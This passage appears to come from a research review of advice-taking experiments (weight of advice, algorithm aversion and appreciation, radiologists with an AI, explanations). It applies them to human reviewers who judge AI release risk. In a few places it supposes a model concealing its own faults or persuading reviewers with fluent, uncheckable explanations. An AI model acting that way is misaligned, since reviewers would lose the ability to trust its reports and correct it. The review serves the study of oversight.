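In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) gave participants a low, medium or high level of training on a task in which some judgments mattered more than others, then tested them with advice but without feedback. According to Yaniv, people moved about 20 to 30% of the way toward the advice. Even experienced participants took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer interpret as reluctance to reject help completely. Everyone took more advice from advisors with more experience than themselves.

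Experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments as on the others. *Taking advice* attributes this to a wish to share responsibility when a mistake would be serious. A reviewer with the same wish could rely on a model's opinion, regardless of its quality, because doing so would make the decision easier to defend later.

### The meta-analysis

Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 results from 129 independent datasets, covering 17,296 people. The average weight on advice was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), meaning that people moved 39% of the way toward the advice. The strongest predictor of this weight was what researchers told participants about the advisor. People moved 32% of the way if the description suggested low quality, 37% if it was neutral and 48% if it suggested high quality.

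A good description therefore increases the weight people give to advice more clearly than a bad one reduces it. Bailey and colleagues conclude that low and neutral descriptions had the same effect, although their combined statistical model showed a small difference (p = 0.037). They also conclude that the perceived quality of advice affects how people weigh it but its actual accuracy does not. The evidence that accuracy has no effect is thin, because they could establish the accuracy of the advice for only 35% of the results and left accuracy out of the combined model.

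Age, gender and the individualism of participants' countries did not predict how much weight participants gave to advice. Neither did the number of advisors or whether people could decline advice, but fewer than 6% of the studies varied either of these. A bonus for accuracy predicted the weight when Bailey and colleagues analyzed it alone, but not when they controlled for the other factors.

When participants knew nothing useful about the advisor, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as forecasts and ratings. An estimate of an AI system's risk is closer to the second kind, so reviewers might give a model's opinion more weight than the overall average suggests. But reviewers are specialists with strong first opinions, and such people moved least in Yaniv's experiments.

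The true average may be somewhat below 0.39. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights were less likely to be published. Researchers also commonly record a weight of zero when someone moves away from the advice, which raises the average. Hardly any of the variation between results came from sampling error, so weights truly differ between experiments, and 0.39 is a poor guide to any particular setting.

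It is also hard to say how far 0.39 falls below the right weight. In many experiments the advisor is an expert, as *Context of advice* points out, so a person who weighs both estimates equally still gives the advice too little weight. The right weight is also higher when the advice is an average of several opinions. In an example from Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, a person sees the average of four other people's independent estimates. If all five people are equally accurate, that average should get a weight of 0.8.

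People do not adjust enough for the number of advisors. According to Yaniv (2012), participants give other people's opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight. This wastes information when the advisors are independent. It would be a smaller mistake for a reviewer consulting several models from one developer, because the models' errors overlap so much that the eighth opinion adds very little.

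### Ignoring, adopting or compromising

An average weight of 0.39 means that people move 39% of the way to the advisor's estimate on average, but individual responses vary. Some people keep their first estimate, some switch to the advisor's, and the rest settle on a figure in between. The average weight is the share who adopt the advice plus the product of the share who compromise and their own average weight. If 30 out of 100 people ignore the advice, 10 adopt it and 60 go halfway, the average is 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.5, or 0.40, even though nobody moved 40% of the way.

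Suppose 100 reviewers each put the chance of a serious fault at 5%, and a model's estimate is 25%. Thirty reviewers stay at 5%, 60 move to 15% and 10 move to 25%. If the company stops any release with an estimated risk above 14%, 70 reviewers would stop this one. If all 100 had instead moved 40% of the way, which is the same average weight, they would all be at 13% and none would stop it.

Løhre and Halkjelsvik report that in Soll and Larrick's 2009 work and three other studies, people kept their first estimate 25 to 60% of the time and fully adopted the advice 2 to 13% of the time. In Soll and Larrick's data, people averaged the two estimates 17 to 25% of the time. Soll and Larrick concluded that people often try to pick the better of the two estimates when combining them would be more accurate.

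Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, model how people use advice in two steps. A person first makes a quick choice to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Only those who compromise then face the harder question of how far to move. The model estimates the two steps separately, so a factor such as the distance between the advice and the person's own estimate can affect the choice and the size of the compromise differently.

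Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed an experiment by Schultze and colleagues on distances between European capitals. People gave little weight to advice that was either very close to their own estimate or very far from it. They gave close advice little weight because they often declined it outright. The general tendency to discount advice came mainly from people who did compromise but stayed too close to their own figure.

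People who keep their own estimate after receiving similar advice may be treating the advice as confirmation. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports experiments in which a good advisor largely agreed with the participant. The participants' estimates and accuracy barely changed, but their confidence rose significantly. The weight of advice does not measure this change in confidence. If a model's own assessment supports a reviewer's view that the model is safe, the reviewer might keep the same risk estimate but become confident enough to cancel an extra test.

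In the conference talk *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied the two-step model to more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies. They report that compromise is the most common response and full adoption is fairly rare. Responses vary a great deal between people and between studies, and in some studies people ignored advice more often than they compromised with it. Part of this variation comes from how researchers design the experiments, so a developer's reviewers may not divide in the same proportions as students.

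### A game show with high stakes

Most of these experiments offered participants no more than a few dollars, and only the researchers saw their answers. Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied *Alle mot 1* ("All against 1"), a game show on Norwegian public television where more is at stake. Contestants estimate quantities such as how far a cow walks in 24 hours, and they win a round if they come closer than the average estimate of viewers playing at home. The prize can reach 100,000 kroner, about $10,000.

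The format matches the judge-advisor experiment, except that contestants choose when to ask for advice. They can use each of three sources once: friends or family, celebrities in the studio, and the average estimate of viewers from their hometown. Over five seasons, 49 contestants took advice on 147 questions, and Løhre and Halkjelsvik could calculate a weight for 144 of them.

The average weight on advice was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.64), so contestants moved more than halfway toward the advice. They adopted it completely 22% of the time and ignored it 12% of the time, roughly the reverse of the laboratory pattern. In the later seasons, nobody asked for advice in the opening round, but about 85% did in each of the last two rounds, where the sums were largest.

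This may be evidence that high stakes end egocentric discounting, but the weight contestants gave the advice had no relation to the amount at stake in the final round, which varied from 3,000 to 90,000 kroner between contestants. That comparison covers only 39 judgments, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

Several other features of the show could explain the high weight. Contestants decided in front of an audience and the advisors. Advisors usually explained how they reached their figure. Contestants had asked for the advice, although those who saved it until the end, when they more or less had to use it, gave it similar weight. The questions were also very hard. In ordinary experiments, Gino and Moore (2007), whom Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite, found weights of about 0.4 on easy tasks and 0.52 to 0.54 on difficult ones, so difficulty might account for most of the difference.

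Contestants may have given the hometown average too little weight. It typically combined hundreds or thousands of guesses, so a contestant who counted each viewer's opinion the same as their own would have given it a weight close to 1. Contestants gave it 0.61, about the same as they gave the celebrities.

The advice hardly improved contestants' accuracy. Their answers missed by about 22% of the scale on average, and they would have missed by the same amount if they had always ignored the advice or always adopted it. Always averaging their own guess with the advisor's would have reduced the error only to 21%. On 117 of the 147 questions, both guesses were too high or both were too low, so averaging them would not have cancelled out the errors.

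### Do people discount advice because they cannot see the reasons?

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own answer but not the advisor's. A participant who answers 1905 may remember something about Edwardian steamships, but sees only advisor K's answer of 1830, without the reasons for it. People who know more can think of more reasons for their own answer, so on this account they should give advice less weight, as the knowledgeable participants did.

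That finding is weak support, because an ideal judge would do the same. In Yaniv's first experiment, the more knowledgeable half missed by 46 years before seeing advice and the other half by 66, while the advisors missed by 50. If the errors were independent, the formula for combining two estimates would give the advice a weight of roughly 0.47 for the first group and 0.64 for the second. The actual weights were 0.20 and 0.33. The two groups differed about as much as their accuracy warranted, but the low weights in both groups still need explaining.

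A better test would give two groups of judges the same estimate from the same advisor, and show only one group the advisor's reasons. If ignorance of the reasons causes the discounting, the group that sees them should give the advice more weight, provided the reasons are about as good as the judges' own. Poor reasons should lower the weight. Judges who can see both sets of reasons equally well should also favor their own answer only as much as its greater accuracy justifies. A small rise in the weight would fit the explanation but would mean that something else causes most of the discounting.

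The evidence from advice between people mostly counts against this explanation. Løhre and Halkjelsvik report that Soll and Mannes (2011) did not find support for it. The game show results fit it, since advisors gave their reasons and contestants shifted their answers substantially towards the advice, but the show differed in too many other ways to attribute the shift to the reasons.

Trouche and colleagues (2018) showed participants advice alongside altered versions of the participants' own first estimates. People have no stored reasons for a figure they never gave, so if they still favour it because they believe it is theirs, knowing their own reasons cannot be the whole cause of the preference. Bailey and colleagues cite this work as a challenge to Yaniv's explanation, but they left its four results out of their average because the first estimates were not genuine.

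### Overconfidence and anchoring

People may also discount advice because they think they are better than average. Yaniv rejects this, arguing that a general bias in one's own favour would not explain why people's use of advice varies with how much they know and how good the advice is. But someone who consistently underestimates their own errors can still trust good advisors more than poor ones and rely on advice more when unsure.

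A fairly ordinary amount of overconfidence would be enough to produce the average weight of 0.39 in the meta-analysis, though these figures don't show that overconfidence is the cause. With independent errors, 0.39 is the right weight for a person whose typical error is 20% smaller than the advisor's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it is right for someone whose error is 14% smaller. A person who is no better than the advisor, but believes they are better by that much, would therefore give the advice a weight of 0.39. Yaniv's weight of 0.27 requires a stronger belief, that one's own errors are about 40% smaller than the advisor's.

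Anchoring is another possible explanation. Judges commit to a number, see it again beside the advice, and may adjust too little from it. Yaniv considers a related idea, that people want to stay consistent with their earlier answers, but argues that his experiments gave them little reason to, because participants answered privately, earned money for accuracy and did not have to justify their answers.

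That argument counts against pride or a fear of looking inconsistent as explanations, but a number can act as an anchor without either. The stronger evidence against anchoring is that discounting sometimes disappears while the procedure stays the same. Yaniv's less knowledgeable participants gave about half the weight to other students' real answers when those answers were far from their own. The game-show contestants had also committed to a first estimate, and they moved past the midpoint. Anchoring may contribute, but giving a first answer is not enough by itself to make people give advice a low weight.

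In a real review, a specialist who has signed a draft saying that the risk is low must face colleagues and defend a published position. Judge-advisor experiments such as Yaniv's were mostly run without these pressures, so their results may understate how firmly the specialist would hold to a first opinion.

### Discounting as protection against bad advice

In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery argues that discounting advice is reasonable when some advisors may mislead. Jaquiery accepts that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but they bring expectations from ordinary life, and people don't revise their general expectations about others' honesty during an hour in a laboratory.

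*Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, another chapter, simulates populations whose advice-taking evolves over time in three situations where discounting advice might be beneficial: advisors occasionally give bad advice on purpose, advisors' estimates are less accurate than the judge's own, or the population is divided into cautious and confident people who express the same degree of certainty differently. Jaquiery treats the simulations as a proof of concept. They show that discounting can evolve under plausible conditions, but not that human discounting evolved this way.

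There is some direct evidence that suspicion lowers the weight people give to advice. In Jaquiery's small experiment with labelled advisors, participants rated each piece of advice for honesty before giving a final answer. The eleven who used all three ratings gave a weight of 0.60 to advice they rated honest, 0.32 to advice they rated possibly deceptive and 0.18 to advice they rated deceptive. However, participants may have rated advice as deceptive because it was far from their first estimate, in which case distance would explain both the rating and the weight.

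A contributor to *Decision-making for a social world*, an online discussion, makes a similar evolutionary argument and adds that arguing may have developed as the remedy, since people who are wary of bare claims can still accept a claim after examining the reasons for it. If so, showing reasons should lead people to give advice more weight even if they discount it mainly to protect themselves, and such an increase would not by itself show that Yaniv was right.

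The two explanations differ on which reasons should help. If judges only lack the advisor's reasons, a plausible account of them should be enough. If judges are guarding against being misled, an account they cannot check should do little, since a dishonest advisor could also supply one, but a promise backed by a good record should help even without reasons. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying whether judges can verify the reasons and whether they have grounds to doubt the advisor's honesty. An AI advisor can produce a fluent explanation with very little effort, so a reviewer would have good reason to care whether it can be checked.

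## Experiments on advice and warnings from algorithms

People generally give an algorithm's advice at least as much weight as the same advice from a person. In several experiments they gave it more weight, though still less than it deserved. The main exceptions come from experiments in which people watched an algorithm make mistakes and then had to choose between its forecasts and a human's.

The algorithms range from a formula that averages a few hundred guesses to a neural network that reads X-rays, but none assessed itself. A reviewer who asks a model about its own faults has reason to suspect that it is concealing something, while someone who receives a forecast of air traffic or river levels has little reason to. Reviewers may therefore give a self-assessment less weight than participants gave these algorithms.

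### Choosing a forecaster after seeing its mistakes

In the first of five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave 361 people the application files of former business students and asked them to predict how well each student had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. One group first saw the model's predictions for 15 applicants beside the true results, a second made its own predictions and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

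People who had seen the model's results chose it less often, although it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own predictions.

The effect also appeared when participants ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers, a task on which their errors were almost twice as large as the model's, and when they chose between the model's predictions and another participant's. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had not seen it perform, although the difference could have been due to chance in one of the four experiments that made this comparison.

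The effect of seeing the model perform varied in size. In Dietvorst and colleagues' largest experiment, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Participants in the first experiment also estimated how often each forecaster came within 5 percentiles of the truth. The average payments show how often each forecaster actually did.

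| | Model | Participants themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by people who had seen no results | 47% | 37% |
| Estimate by people who had seen both sets of results | 37% | 32% |
| True share | 18% | 14% |

People who lost confidence in the model were right to do so, because they had expected far too much of it, but they were wrong to remain even more overconfident in themselves. Those who saw both sets of results still estimated that the model was more accurate, and they rated their confidence in the model and the human about equally. But in these experiments, most people who were equally confident in both chose the human.

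Reviewers may find it even harder to compare a model's mistakes fairly with their own. If a model warns about a fault and engineers find nothing, everyone involved learns of the false alarm, but a reviewer who wrongly approved an earlier model may never learn of the mistake.

### The same advice under two labels

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used the judge-advisor method and varied only the label on the advice. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then saw an estimate of 163 pounds attributed either to other participants or to an algorithm. Both labels were truthful because the estimate was an average of 415 earlier guesses. The man weighed 164 pounds. The table shows the weight of advice in this experiment and four others.

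| Task | Advice labelled as an algorithm's | Advice labelled as human | Human source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 | Average of past participants |
| Next week's song chart | 0.37 | 0.21 | Average of 275 people |
| Romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 | 48 people |
| A man's weight, second experiment | 0.50 | 0.35 | One other participant |
| Visual estimate | 0.34 | 0.24 | One person drawn from 314 |

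Participants moved their estimates further toward advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, even when predicting whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 specialist researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, and on average they wrongly expected people to prefer human advice, by 0.14.

In the last experiment in the table, participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, but still too little. They learned that the algorithm drew on the estimates of all 314 people, while the human advice came from one of them. The right weight was therefore nearly 1 for the algorithm and 0.5 for the person. Participants fell short by 0.66 for the algorithm and by 0.26 for the person, so they wasted more of the algorithm's information. A reviewer could likewise trust a model more than a colleague and still give it too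 little weight.

Some older experiments found that people preferred human advice, but the human advisors in them were often experts. In one that Logg and colleagues describe, people imagining themselves as patients followed a recommendation to operate more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. They may have believed that the doctor was more accurate, so the result doesn't necessarily show a dislike of algorithms. Giving people identical advice labeled as human or algorithmic removes differences in actual accuracy, but the label can still affect how accurate they assume it is.

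### Recovery after a bad forecast

Most of these experiments covered a single decision, but a reviewer may consult models from the same developer on one release after another. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) had participants play the manager of a flood protection organisation, deciding how high to stack sandbags over ten rounds. In each round, participants forecast the river's next turning point, saw a forecast from "an algorithm" or "an expert", revised their own, and learned the true level. They lost money for every centimetre of error in either direction.

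Both groups received the same ten forecasts. The first forecast was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting budget, but the other nine were good.

The first error did not reduce the weight on the algorithm noticeably more than the weight on the expert. Only 87 people remained in the analysis, so the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 in the expert's favour to 0.28 in the algorithm's, and a difference near either end would be large compared with the average weight of about 0.36.

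Between the second and tenth rounds, the weight participants gave the algorithm rose by 0.28 more than the weight they gave the expert, or by 0.32 more after adjusting for their initial expectations. Only the adjusted difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, and both figures come from just two of the rounds. The experiment therefore gives moderate evidence that people can regain trust in an algorithm, and weak evidence that they regain it faster than trust in an expert.

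Participants had unusually good conditions for recovery. They learned the correct answer after every round, and the screen showed the advisor's average error over the previous 34 periods, so they could see that the first forecast was not typical. Reviewers seldom get feedback that quickly, if at all. Leffrang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people relied more on an algorithm after watching it improve. Reviewers might likewise rely more on a new version of a model if someone measured the improvement and showed it to them.

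*Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, a 2026 conference talk by Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, reported two preregistered experiments that tried to produce algorithm aversion. Participants received feedback showing that the algorithm was good but imperfect, and the advice they saw differed only in its label. They still gave the advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. Advice labelled as a joint product of a person and an algorithm got no more weight than advice labelled as the algorithm's alone.

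### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what participants decided, what the human alternative was, and whether participants had seen the algorithm's errors.

| Experiment | Decision | Human alternative | Errors seen first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, students and air traffic | Whose forecasts to use | Oneself | Varied | Seeing errors made people choose the model less |
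| Dietvorst and colleagues, last experiment | Whose forecasts to use | Another participant | Varied | Seeing errors made people choose the model less |
| Logg and colleagues, air traffic | Whose estimate to use | Oneself | No | 66% chose the algorithm |
| Logg and colleagues, air traffic | Whose estimate to use | Another participant | No | 88% chose the algorithm |
| Logg and colleagues, labelled advice | How far to revise | Other people's advice | No | More weight on the algorithm |
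| Leffrang and colleagues | How far to revise | An expert's advice | Yes, from round two | No clear difference at first, then more weight on the algorithm |
| Darrah and colleagues | How far to revise | A person's advice | Yes | More weight on the algorithm |

In the two air traffic results from Logg and colleagues, participants were equally confident in the algorithm, but more of them rejected it when the alternative was their own estimate than when it was another person's. This is a form of egocentric discounting, and participants might have resisted a human advisor in the same way. An experiment that only lets participants choose between their own estimate and an algorithm's therefore can't show whether they distrust algorithms or simply favor their own judgment.

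The kind of decision matters because a choice between forecasters is all or nothing. People who believe their own forecasts are slightly better than an algorithm's should choose their own every time, but if they can revise their forecasts, they should still move almost halfway towards the algorithm's. A small loss of confidence in the algorithm can therefore reverse a choice while barely changing the weight of advice. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify the forecasts even slightly. This fits the explanation, although people may also like having some control.

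The experiments in which people saw errors also made different comparisons. Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had seen the algorithm err with people who had not, while Darrah and colleagues compared an imperfect algorithm with an equally imperfect person. Both results can be true if errors reduce people's trust in an algorithm but leave it higher than their trust in a person.

People tend to favour algorithms in tasks like revising a risk estimate after reading a model's assessment. When a reviewer has already recommended release and the model recommends delay, the task is closer to choosing between the reviewer's own judgment and the model's. If the reviewer also remembers the model's past false alarms, all the conditions that produced algorithm aversion are present.

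The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision makers, who must choose whether to follow it. It reports a strong "human superiority effect" in decisions, which seems to contradict the experiments with labelled estimates. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap, since consumer recommendations often involve personal taste, while a man's weight has a correct answer.

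Another meta-analysis, by Hirmas, Leib, Köbis and Shalvi at the University of Amsterdam, could help explain the disagreement. Shalvi's (2023) call for data, *Meta-analysis*, lists choices between advisors, ratings of trust, and revisions after advice as separate outcomes. The project also accepts experiments that compare the use of algorithmic advice with a theoretical benchmark. Without such a benchmark, an experiment can show that people prefer an algorithm to a person but not whether they give its advice enough weight.

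### Forecasters by profession

Reviewers are specialists, so results from students and online workers may not apply to them. In their final main experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 national security professionals, most of them US government employees or contractors. Both groups estimated the man's weight and the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017.

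The online workers gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from algorithms or people, less than the 0.30 typical of advice experiments. They resembled Yaniv's more knowledgeable participants, who also moved less towards other people's advice. Because the professionals heavily discounted human advice too, their behaviour doesn't look like algorithm aversion.

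When both groups received algorithmic advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online workers', and Logg and colleagues conclude that this was because the professionals discounted the advice. That conclusion rests on only three events, and the advice on them was mixed. It gave the cyber sanctions a probability of 12%, and they happened two days before the deadline. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible), the advice averaged 0.68 over the three events, while answering 50% each time would have scored 0.5. Studies would need more events to show how much accuracy professionals usually lose by ignoring such advice.

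Dietvorst and colleagues cite similar evidence from a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, in which people with more expertise relied less on a formula and performed worse as a result. But specialists are right to discount advice that is less accurate than their own judgment, so a better test is whether they also discount an algorithm that outperforms them.

### Radiologists and an AI more accurate than most of them

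According to the review *Advice taking in medical decision making*, researchers have traditionally studied lay people making low-stakes everyday judgements, and have only more recently turned to experts working on problems from their own field. In one of the larger experiments with experts, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals.

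Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI system's predictions, or with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 labelled X-rays and used only the image. It gave a probability for each possible abnormality. The radiologists marked their own probability on a slider and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

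Before starting, the participants learned how the AI worked and how it had compared with radiologists in earlier research, and they saw its predictions for 50 example patients. They knew far more about it than participants in most advice experiments know about their source of advice. At the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

The experiment had three versions:

- 159 radiologists read a different set of 15 patients under each of the four conditions.
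- 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings.
- 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

The second and third versions show how the same radiologist's estimate for the same patient changed when the AI's prediction was available.

No definitive test exists for most of these abnormalities, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every patient, and counted an abnormality as present if the average of the specialists' probability estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that panel. The main findings held when the researchers set the standard in several other ways.

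By this measure, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their estimates were on average 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history, in contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with the radiologist's unaided estimate would have been more accurate than the AI alone, so the two sources contained different information.

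Gains and losses cancelled out in this average. The AI improved accuracy when its prediction was close to zero and reduced it when the prediction was in the middle of the range. It also made radiologists more accurate when they had been unsure, and less accurate when they had been confident that an abnormality was absent. With the AI, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Rieger, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis with a similar finding, that people and AI working together did not, on average, outperform whichever of the two did better alone.

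### How the radiologists departed from Bayes' rule

Someone who uses Bayes' rule correctly should on average gain from extra information, or at worst lose nothing. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to the estimates of the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the AI:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

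A radiologist who follows Bayes' rule has b = 1 and d = 1, and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for the overlap between the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own reading. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. Because b was 0.26, a prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 6 multiplied them by only about 1.6. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI's prediction automation neglect.

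The 0.26 isn't comparable with the average weight of 0.39 in advice experiments, because it applies to the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, not the distance between two estimates. The radiologists also received no advice from colleagues, so the experiment can't show whether they would have discounted a person's opinion less.

The AI made some estimates worse because the radiologists not only underweighted its prediction but also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Underweighting alone would still have improved their estimates, because a radiologist with b between 0 and 1 and no other error moves in the right direction but stops too soon.

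Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist studies a patient's X-ray and puts the probability at 40%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Suppose also that 33% of patients who receive this pair of estimates have the abnormality. The radiologist should then lower the estimate from 40% to 33%.

A radiologist who ignores the overlap compares the AI's 30% with the usual 10% and treats it as fresh evidence that the abnormality is present. On its own, the AI's prediction would multiply the odds by about 3.9, but with b at 0.26 the multiplier falls to 1.4. Taking d as 1 for simplicity, the radiologist's estimate rises from 40% to 49%, even though the AI's estimate was only 30%.

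The radiologists' estimates followed this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they gave higher probabilities on average with the AI than without it, although under Bayes' rule they should have given lower ones. Versions of the equation that allowed for the overlap fitted the data much less well. The fit doesn't show the cause, since the radiologists may have reasoned badly or may have misunderstood how the AI's predictions related to their own.

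The two errors partly offset each other in this example. If the radiologist had given the AI's prediction full weight while still ignoring the overlap, the estimate would have risen to 72% instead of 49%. Training people to trust an AI more could therefore make some of their judgements worse unless they also learn which information both they and the AI have.

Reviewers face the same problem when they and a model have seen the same test results. Suppose 5% of models have a serious fault, and the test results lead a reviewer to estimate a 20% risk for the model under review. A second model, given the same results, estimates 10%. That may be a reason for the reviewer to lower their estimate, but they might take it as a further warning because 10% is twice the usual rate.

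Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. A developer whose procedures leave release decisions to people cannot copy this directly. It could record each reviewer's estimate before showing the model's, then combine the two with a formula. But to set the formula's weights, it would need past cases with known outcomes, and developers have few of those.

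### Following an algorithm that is wrong

Automation bias means following an automated system when other evidence should have led to a different decision. Agarwal and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a person who gives the AI's information more weight than their own (b greater than d). The typical radiologist did not have automation bias in this narrower sense, but some judgements showed it in the broader sense, because an uncertain prediction drew radiologists away from correct answers based on the X-ray.

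Leffrang and colleagues report that in a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra, nearly 80% of participants wrongly agreed with a flawed computer system that gave advice on criminal law. Logg and colleagues describe earlier work by Dijkstra and colleagues in which people agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an expert system rather than a person. In the 1999 experiment, this preference persisted even after participants had seen the system make a mistake.

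Dijkstra's system offered arguments, whereas the forecasting models in the experiments on algorithm aversion produced only numbers, which participants could compare with the true results to see how far off they were. People without legal training may find it harder to recognise a flawed legal argument. Many reviewers would have similar trouble finding flaws in a model's fluent explanation of why an untested behaviour is harmless.

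A person who follows a wrong answer is not necessarily biased. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a reviewer does so 80% of the time, with independent errors. Only the AI is right on 18% of questions and only the reviewer is right on 8%, so they disagree on 26%. A reviewer with no other evidence should follow the AI whenever they disagree, even though the AI will be wrong in about three disagreements out of ten. An experiment on automation bias therefore needs to give people evidence that the AI is wrong in the particular case and measure whether they use it.

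Reviewers can also make both errors at once. The professionals in the forecasting experiment discounted all advice, but the radiologists gave the AI too little weight on average and still followed it in cases where they should not have. Measuring only the average weight a reviewer gives the AI would miss the second error.

### Warnings and reassurances

Most of these experiments used numerical estimates, so they provide little direct evidence about warnings. The radiology experiment comes closest to separating warnings from reassurances, because a prediction near zero works as a reassurance that an abnormality is absent and a high one works as a warning.

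When the AI's prediction was reassuring (below 20%), radiologists lowered their estimates on average and became more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues checked whether radiologists only revised upwards, perhaps out of fear of lawsuits, and the data did not support this. Vague warnings, with predictions in the middle of the range, made them less accurate. Strong warnings were too rare for firm conclusions, although accuracy seemed to improve when the prediction was between 60% and 80%.

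The reassurances worked partly because this AI was good at recognising normal X-rays. Nobody has shown that language models are equally good at recognising safe models, so a reviewer who responds to reassurance as the radiologists did could be making a mistake.

The conditions of a release review could also lead people to discount warnings more than reassurances. Staff who have worked on a model for months probably expect it to be safe. A warning would then be further from their own estimate than a reassurance, and in Yaniv's experiments knowledgeable people gave distant advice the least weight. Confidence in one's own judgment has a similar effect. In one experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, some participants earned a bonus for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easy target. They were more confident in their own predictions than participants with stricter targets, and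 less likely to choose the model's predictions over their own.

The earlier example of 1,000 models, in which 50 are faulty and 125 give a warning, shows the effect of such a difference. Suppose a reviewer gives a warning only 0.26 of its proper weight but gives the absence of a warning full weight. The reviewer's estimate of the risk rises from 5% to 7.7% after a warning, instead of 24%, and falls to 2.3% without one. The average estimate across all 1,000 models is then about 3%, although the true rate is 5%. If the reviewer gave both warnings and their absence 0.26 of their proper weight, the average would be about 4.5%.

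Experience could widen the gap, because false alarms are easier to see than missed faults. Engineers who investigate every warning in this example will find 95 false alarms. But they can't tell the 20 faulty models that triggered no warning from the 855 sound ones that also triggered none, until a faulty one causes an incident. If reviewers lose trust in an algorithm when they see it err, as the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study did, they will start to distrust its warnings long before they question the cases where it gives none.

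## Experiments on showing people the evidence behind an AI's advice

People who see why an AI gave its advice are often more willing to accept it, but in several experiments they also accepted wrong advice more readily. They became better at telling right advice from wrong mainly when the evidence made the answer easy to check.

Yaniv argued that people discount advice because they can't see the advisor's reasons. If so, showing people the reasons should lead them to give the advice more weight, but it won't necessarily make them better at judging when the advice is right. Suppose a reviewer believes half of a model's true warnings and half of its false ones. If adding an explanation to each warning raises both figures to 80%, the explanations have increased the model's influence without helping the reviewer tell true warnings from false ones.

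Evidence is checkable if a reviewer can use it to find out whether the advice is right without having to trust the model. It is persuasive if it only makes the advice more believable, whether or not the advice is right. The difference depends partly on the reviewer, since a mathematical proof is checkable for someone who can follow it and merely persuasive for everyone else.

### A pricing model with visible workings

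*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) came close to testing Yaniv's prediction directly. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Everyone who had the model's help saw the same predictions for the same apartments. Some also saw the formula behind the predictions, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others did not. The formula used either two features of the apartment or eight.

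In the third experiment, 999 people priced 12 apartments before they heard about the model, then revised their prices after seeing its predictions. The weight of advice, which measures how far people moved toward the predictions, did not differ significantly between people who saw the two-feature formula and people who had the eight-feature black box (p = 0.2). Labeling the source of the black-box predictions a "model" or a "human expert" also made no significant difference.

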